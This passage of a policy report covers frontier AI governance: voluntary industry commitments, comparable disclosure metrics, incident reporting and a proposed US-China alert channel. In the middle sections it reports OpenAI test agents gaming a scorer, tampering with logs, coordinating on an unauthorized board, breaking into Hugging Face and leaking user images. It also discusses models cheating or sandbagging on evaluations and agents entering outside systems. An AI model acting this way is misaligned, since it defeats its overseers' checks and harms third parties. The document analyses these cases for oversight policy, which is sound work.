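These are more precise than anything in the 2023 commitments. In January, anyone will be able to ask the six companies whether they have hired an auditor and expect a yes or a no. But the companies have not said when the later, harder steps must be done, which are finishing the audits and having controls beyond the minimum working. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but set no date for agreeing on any. For now each company writes its own minimum, so the six minimums may differ.

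It is also unclear how closely the government will watch the companies. On the day of the signing, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, now seems to have that role. It started work in October, telling developers to report incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

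The signers disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

No one can yet judge whether the companies will keep the Accord, since its first deadline is weeks away. Five of the six signers, all except xAI, also made the 2023 commitments. Their scores on those averaged 71%, ranging from 50% for Nvidia to 83% for OpenAI. If the pattern holds, the companies will hire the auditors and form the teams on time, but outsiders will struggle to find out what the auditors saw.

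### Promises that changed

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It removed this commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. The company also argued that one developer could not achieve some of the old policy's strongest protections alone, and that governments had done little to make other developers follow.

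The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises regular public reports on risk. It would still consider delaying development, but only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision publicly.

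Anthropic's change drew heavy criticism that autumn. On 18 November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the dropped commitment as evidence. By 24 November, the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

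The critics have a strong argument that such promises are unreliable. A promise to pause matters only when a company has something to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition was giving it more to lose. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain. It is hard to see how much of that promise remains if the decision depends on which company is ahead.

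But Anthropic's reasoning is also the best argument for shared standards. If a company can't stop alone without falling behind its rivals, a rule that binds several of them could achieve what one company's promise could not. Countries have the same problem. If all American developers were bound by a pause, they would face similar pressure as soon as a Chinese company seemed likely to overtake them, and they or their government could withdraw for the reason Anthropic gave.

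Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the change rather than breaking its commitment in secret. But a foreign government that was counting on the limit loses it either way. A useful shared standard would therefore need rules for changing it, such as a notice period long enough for others to respond.

### An industry standards body

By July 2026 the heads of the three leading American developers had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026) found in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on independent testing and on a body led by the United States, but disagreed about how much power Washington should have over that body. Hassabis modeled his plan on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator.

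The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now discussing, would put off that disagreement by starting without government oversight. FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, has far more power than a voluntary club, because it writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. US law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to belong, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules. Brokers fund FINRA through fees, so industry money alone does not rule out serious supervision. It matters more that a broker cannot choose its own examiner, or leave over a finding and carry on business as before.

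Under the Accord, a developer can choose its auditor. It could presumably also leave the new authority, unless a law or its customers deterred it. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon might never join. Even so, if three developers agreed on a single test report and a single incident form, outsiders would have a standard for comparing them, which the six signers of the Accord still lack.

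## What facts about AI development can every company report in the same way?

A common report form for AI developers would need to cover at least six subjects: the computing power used in training, test results, models used only inside the company, the share of research that AI does, safeguards, and security. Companies already publish something on most of these, but seldom in a form that lets readers compare one company with another.

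| Item | What companies publish now | Can a reader compare two companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Occasional remarks; most figures are outsiders' estimates | Yes, once companies agree on which computing counts |
| Capability tests | Scores with many new models | Only where the test conditions match |
| Internal models | Very little | No |
| Research done by AI | Anthropic's estimate for August 2026 | Not without a common list of tasks |
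| Safeguards | Descriptions in safety frameworks, and some counts from Anthropic | Descriptions to some extent, counts hardly at all |
| Security | General descriptions | Hardly at all |

### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Two companies can report it in the same unit and still count it differently. One might report only the final training run, while another adds failed runs and experiments. A company can also train a small model on the output of a much larger one and report only the operations used to train the small model.

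Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be far too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

SB 53 also uses that figure as its threshold for frontier models. The law still applies to Anthropic if the company has trained even one model above the threshold, but Anthropic would not have to produce the reports required with each new frontier model for its models below it. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, so a model could fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

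backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large stocks of chips, because smaller, unmonitored stocks may soon be enough. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

### How a threshold loses its meaning

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. In other words, a developer needs only about a sixth of the computing power to reach the same level of ability a year later. Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10^26 operations because models trained with that much have a worrying ability. If the estimate holds, the ability soon becomes available far below the threshold:

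| Years after the rule | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for a 116-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 278 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 |

After three years the requirement has fallen by a factor of 216 (6 × 6 × 6), and a developer could train the worrying model with less than half a percent of the threshold. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, 370 chips would be enough, with each chip performing 10^15 operations a second as in the earlier example.

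The true rate probably varies with a model's size. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes experiments in which new algorithms saved proportionally more computing power in larger training runs. The efficiency of small runs may therefore improve less than sixfold a year, and the table may understate how many chips a developer would need in the third year.

A government could lower the threshold every year, but a limit of 4.6 × 10^23 would also cover many harmless models. California would struggle to keep up anyway. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the state's Attorney General change the law's definitions, but the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the following January. So a recommendation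 made on 1 January 2027 would normally change the law in January 2028, after another year of efficiency gains.

Computing power is still worth reporting. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and large amounts are expensive and hard to hide. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress but calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Computing power is more useful for deciding which developers must report than for judging how dangerous a model is.

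### Test scores

A test score depends on both the model and how it is tested. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. With five attempts, it has a 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, chance of solving the problem at least once. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore honestly report scores of 20% and 67% if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed five.

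The tools a model can use during a test also affect its results. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined four measures of AI progress and found that progress had sped up on three of them, apparently with the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The fourth showed no acceleration, possibly because it allowed models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, though Epoch AI also had little earlier data for that test.

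Even careful testers sometimes change the test conditions from one model to another. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR ran each model about eight times on each task and used the same scaffold for most models. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through several steps. METR modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. That seems reasonable, but readers comparing scores should know about it.

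Models can also cheat on a test or deliberately do badly. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to review the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating but suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Testers therefore need some information that only the developer can provide.

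A common protocol would have to fix at least:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the prompts, tools and scaffold
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best result
- the time and computing power allowed for each task
- what counts as cheating, and how testers look for it
- how hard testers tried to draw out the ability, for instance with extra training

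Results from tests with human participants are even harder to compare. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success rates between the two groups shows how much the model helps, but it also depends on who the novices are. Two companies would have to recruit similar people before anyone could compare their results.

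However, companies would not need to run exactly the same tests. Epoch AI combines results from different tests using a statistical method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as σ(a(θ − b)), where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. Two companies' models could be placed on one scale even if the companies had run mostly different tests, as long as the tests overlapped enough to link the results.

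According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic uses its own version of the index, which combines public and internal tests. Outsiders cannot reproduce its scores without the internal tests. Any shared set of tests would also need to be replaced regularly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

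### A number that needs no prompt

In November, OpenAI published a measure that avoids some of these problems. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as coding and receives rewards for doing them well. Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage. For a test text of N tokens it is

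loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Nobody has to choose a prompt, a tool or a number of attempts.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

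Two days later, METR had used the data to estimate how fast loss was falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one. A government considering a pacing agreement would want to know which rate to expect.

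The finding is uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how the models divide text into tokens.

Companies' losses per token are also hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one divides the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but companies also test on different texts. When Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, readers could compare only the curve's shape with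 OpenAI's (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test text. They worry more that companies could game the test. For example, a company could train an excellent model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

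Loss also doesn't capture the ability that models gain from reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports two examples from Kaplan in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3 and attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

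Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These objections apply more to setting limits than to reporting figures. A company has little reason to distort a figure it reports only for information, but a strong reason to do so once its permission to train its next model depends on that figure.

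### Inside the company

Some of the most important facts concern work that customers never see. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures for them.

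For the first measure, Anthropic listed about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from none to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

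Another company could use the same scale and still get a number that can't be compared with the first company's. If a company lists 100 equally weighted tasks and AI leads 26 of them, AI's share is 26%. If the company splits each of those 26 tasks in two, the share becomes 52 out of 126, or 41%, even though the work hasn't changed. A standard would need one list of tasks, fixed weights, and preferably a grader that the company did not build.

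The figures on safeguards have a different weakness, because they depend on both how the agents behave and how well the monitor works. In August, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked more than 20,000 actions, or about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. A second company with a lower rate might have better-behaved agents or a worse monitor. To find out which, testers could plant the same forbidden actions at both companies and report how many each monitor caught.

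Computing power is easier to divide into categories. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure in which a company logs every job, converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs into categories and publishes each category's share, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's main example, research to make models more capable takes 64% of the total, serving customers 19%, idle chips 7%, and safety filters and other research 4% each. The remaining 2% goes to work that both serves customers and feeds back into training.

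It is difficult to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a broad definition in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, because wrongly including a harmless project matters less than missing a project that speeds up AI progress. Dean and Larsen consider their own basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect a company cutting capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20%, as in their example of pacing, but not a company exceeding a limit by two percentage points.

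Companies report least about internal models and security. A company could report how many internal models above an agreed level it uses, when it finished training each, and when its researchers began using them. Without those dates, nobody could check whether companies followed a rule to wait before using a new model for AI research. On security, a company could give the date of its last outside break-in test and the kind of attacker simulated, without describing the weaknesses found.

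### What the rules already require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all require safety frameworks. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments for each new frontier model and to send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's law with those of California and Illinois and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

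The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. Signatories also describe how each model should behave, according to a GovAI brief by Alan Chan. The Code is the closest of the three to a common declaration because it comes with a documentation form that includes training compute. SB 53 has no such form, so two companies' frameworks can both comply and still be hard to compare.

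SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In the Carnegie Endowment's November study of the law's first year, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues found documented cases of models exploiting unknown software flaws and entering outside databases without permission, risks once considered hypothetical. The study calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California must expand its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Incident reporting has already fallen short, since the law did not cover OpenAI's July break-in (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

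ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California's law offers no systematic way to check what companies disclose, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, according to Moses.

### What disclosure costs

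Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of its progress, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. The figures don't reveal OpenAI's methods, so they probably help competitors only a little. Kaplan's remark about computing power may have revealed more. A Chinese developer with few chips now knows that some leading models needed fewer chips than outsiders had thought, and that better algorithms might be enough to catch up.

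Security details are even riskier to report. An exact account of where a company keeps its model weights, or which attacks its monitors miss, would help a thief. Criminals can also use test results to choose which model to misuse, especially if anyone can download it.

Disclosure by one company can encourage its rivals to disclose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers who value them. Anthropic published its loss curve 12 days after OpenAI published its own, and after Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic to do so. This is encouraging, but it is only one exchange between two leading companies. A developer that was far behind, or had something to hide, would feel less pressure to disclose.

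Companies could limit the drawbacks of disclosure by publishing broad figures, such as how they divide their computing power, and giving exact training totals and security findings to a regulator in confidence. That works within one country. But the Chinese government cannot see what Anthropic reports to California in confidence, and the US government cannot see what DeepSeek tells Chinese officials. Unless governments agree on a way to exchange or check the confidential information, they can rely only on what foreign companies publish.

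## How would incident reports pass between companies and between countries?

An incident must go through five steps before anyone abroad can learn from it. Somebody must notice it, judge it serious enough to report, and tell the right people. Investigators must then find out why it happened, and other developers must hear the result. If each step worked 80% of the time, only about 33% of incidents (0.8^5) would complete all five.

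### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what outside investigators found. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every exercise. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 of them shared an unauthorized message board. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face.

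The attack lasted several days, so any alarms it set off did not stop it quickly. In a case like this, the victim and the developer each hold part of the evidence. The victim can see that somebody has entered its systems, but may not be able to tell that the intruder is an AI agent, or whose agent it is. The developer has the agents' transcripts but may not be reading them. GovAI notes that the public learned of this and similar incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

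The next step was to decide whether anyone had to report it. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The act reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
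- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

These definitions probably explain why state officials placed the break-in below the threshold. It involved a loss of control but no known injuries. The fourth kind is the closest match, because agents tried to tamper with logs. However, the investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and only rarely to hide from people.

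European rules fit the case better. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Signatories must later send a final report with their own analysis of the cause. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But as GovAI points out, EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

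Other developers might also have wanted an early warning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between Frontier Model Forum members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to share information about flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, threats of unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that attacks another company on its own initiative does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice.

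### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI went beyond its legal duties by letting outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company, according to METR's statement as reposted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the exercises, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. After the investigation, METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

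But the investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the period, 7 to 13 July. LessWrong readers who discussed the report listed further limits:

- The investigators had seven questions to answer, which did not include why the behavior arose or whether it was part of a broader pattern.
- They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
- They had so little time that they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although a version of it had played a small part in the attack. In one case its summary left out how deceptive an agent had been.

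One reader also objected that OpenAI could redact the report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

OpenAI later said, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, that five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, six days after the chosen period ended. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's rogue agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

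The investigation still produced a lesson that other developers could use immediately. The investigators estimated that agents could not break into 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs through the intended flaw, and an agent facing an impossible task has more reason to cheat. Other companies using the same exercises could learn about this problem only because OpenAI had agreed to let the investigators in and publish.

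### What GovAI would change

GovAI's September brief makes seven recommendations, which cover all five steps:

| Step | Recommendation | Likely effect in the July case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer; specify which data developers must keep | Hugging Face could have identified the intruders more easily |
| Classification | Cover near misses; cover incidents during training, testing and internal use | OpenAI would probably have had to report to California |
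| Notice | Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI would have risked less by reporting |
| Investigation | Require independent investigations of the most serious cases | OpenAI might not have chosen the dates and questions |
| Lessons | Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share lessons across the industry | Other developers would have heard about the faulty exercises |

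Many proposals leave out internal use. For example, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require reports only about models that a developer has deployed. This omission matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

Near misses are harder to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes any event that could have caused harm but did not, though it notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident. That wording, taken literally, would cover every dangerous action a monitor blocks. Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 20,000 agent actions in August, so the company alone might have had to file about 650 reports a day. A workable rule could require individual reports only when an agent reached somebody else's systems or got past at least one control,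 and monthly totals for the rest.

Deadlines involve a similar trade-off, between speed and accuracy. California generally allows 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. An early report helps a victim limit the damage, but it is more likely to be wrong. OpenAI's first account of its agents' motive, for example, was wrong. The EU Code sensibly requires a short first report, then updates, then a final report. The first report could state which systems the agents had entered and whether the agents were still active, and leave the cause for later.

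Different readers also need different details. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) stresses getting usable information to the right people in time. A victim needs the addresses the agents used, while another developer needs to know which safeguard failed. Publishing either detail too early could help attackers. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and plans to publish anonymized summaries from 2027.

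A company that reports candidly may also be giving evidence against itself. California's lawsuit over the break-in will remind other companies of this. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system and penalizing those that deliberately misreport. The protection should probably cover the act of reporting but not the harm itself. Otherwise a company could avoid liability for injuring people by reporting the incident.

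### How aviation separates errors from crashes

Aviation has different systems for small errors and for crashes. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA pilots.

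The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it and, unlike the FAA, cannot punish pilots. Pilots, controllers and others send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

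The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates crashes. It can subpoena evidence and takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts, but the board alone decides the probable cause. It cannot fine anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

The Hugging Face break-in clearly belonged in the second system, but METR had none of the board's powers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Confidential reporting would suit smaller cases, but copying NASA's method might not work. NASA can protect a pilot by removing the name from a report because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but readers would recognize OpenAI in a report about 1,200 agents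 and a hacked model platform even without its name. Taking confidential reports from the companies' employees would make more sense, since thousands of people work there.

Aviation also has rules for cross-border investigations. Under the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. When a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators helped Chinese officials recover data from the flight recorders. The two governments can therefore cooperate on a sensitive technical investigation, but three years later China had not published a final report.

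### The US-China incident channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to it that week. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), covers the commitment in one sentence. The countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same commitment but uses the term "AI incidents".

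Neither the US nor China has published a definition of an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Staffing may be difficult. Asia Society finds that no single US institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for talking with other countries about reducing risk, and that China has a similar problem.

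Some incidents could also fall under more than one channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) describes a case from the spring when US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had suggested the ship was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons program, but the claim was a chatbot's mistake. Officials noticed the mistake when military aircraft were already in the air. An hour later, they would have needed to know which channel to use.

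Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a narrow, voluntary channel that the two sides would use routinely as well as in emergencies. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control and misuse by criminals, but leave attacks attributed to a government to other channels. This exclusion would be hard to apply because, in the first hours of an intrusion, the victim may not know whether it faces a runaway agent or a foreign intelligence service. A message from the other government would help most during those hours.

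Routine use matters because earlier lines of communication have failed during crises. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An article on China-US Focus cites such problems and questions whether an AI hotline would be worth much. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who is more hopeful, told Lim and Kok that the channel requires only an acknowledgment that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

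### Earlier agreements on accidents

Three older agreements show what the missing details might look like.

| Agreement | When a party must give notice | What else it requires | How governments have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet accident agreement, 1971 | Immediately, if an unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon, or if warning systems detect unidentified objects or interference, and war could result | Precautions against accidental or unauthorized use; advance notice of some missile launches | Mostly out of public view; the two sides added dedicated notification centers in 1987 |
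| US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | As a rule three to five days before actions that endanger ships or aircraft at sea; also after collisions and other incidents | Safe distances, agreed signals, no simulated attacks, a yearly review | Routinely; the navies kept up their reviews through the tensions of the early 1980s |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | At once, if a radioactive release may cross a border and affect safety in another country | Details of the time, place, likely cause and spread of the release | Japan reported on Fukushima in 2011, though the International Atomic Energy Agency pressed it for more detail |

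The 1971 agreement is closest to the present idea of a hotline, but it applied in too few situations. In November 1979, a training exercise loaded onto a US warning computer made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a massive attack. The story reached the press, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent President Carter a complaint within days. Washington could argue that the agreement did not cover a false alarm the US had caused itself. An AI agreement that covered only catastrophes would leave room for similar arguments.

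The naval agreement worked better, probably because officers used it routinely. They met every year to compare accounts of particular encounters, so they knew one another before a serious one occurred. The American and Chinese militaries have held maritime safety talks since 1998, but China canceled those planned for 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A yearly meeting is useful in a crisis only if both sides keep it separate from their other disputes.

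The 1986 convention followed the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union announced more than two days late, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Neighboring countries can still detect a release that a government doesn't report, but detecting it doesn't force anyone to explain it. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. French experts traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied any accident, and no other government admitted one.

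### Could company reports feed the channel?

Companies have most of the facts a government would need for an alert, but neither government has given them a public role in the channel. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was missing. A government could fix this by requiring each developer to keep a contact on call and to use one short form for urgent reports. The developer would state when the incident began, which systems the agents had entered and from which addresses, and whether it had stopped them.

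EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia could accept that explanation fairly easily. If the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its officials might have taken the intrusion for espionage. An article on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security research center, warns that governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. A prompt American notice listing times and addresses would help, because the ministry could check them against its own logs rather than rely on the American account.

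California's 15-day reporting deadline would be much too slow for a case like OpenAI's, where agents found a way to cheat within four hours. A useful channel would require a first notice within hours, and the companies and governments using it would have to accept that some notices will be wrong.

A government that received a report might still withhold it from other governments. The report could reveal an unreleased model's abilities, or a software flaw that another government could exploit before it was fixed. The government's own spies might have been using the same flaw. Sending an alert also means admitting fault, and the government receiving it may not believe that the event was an accident.

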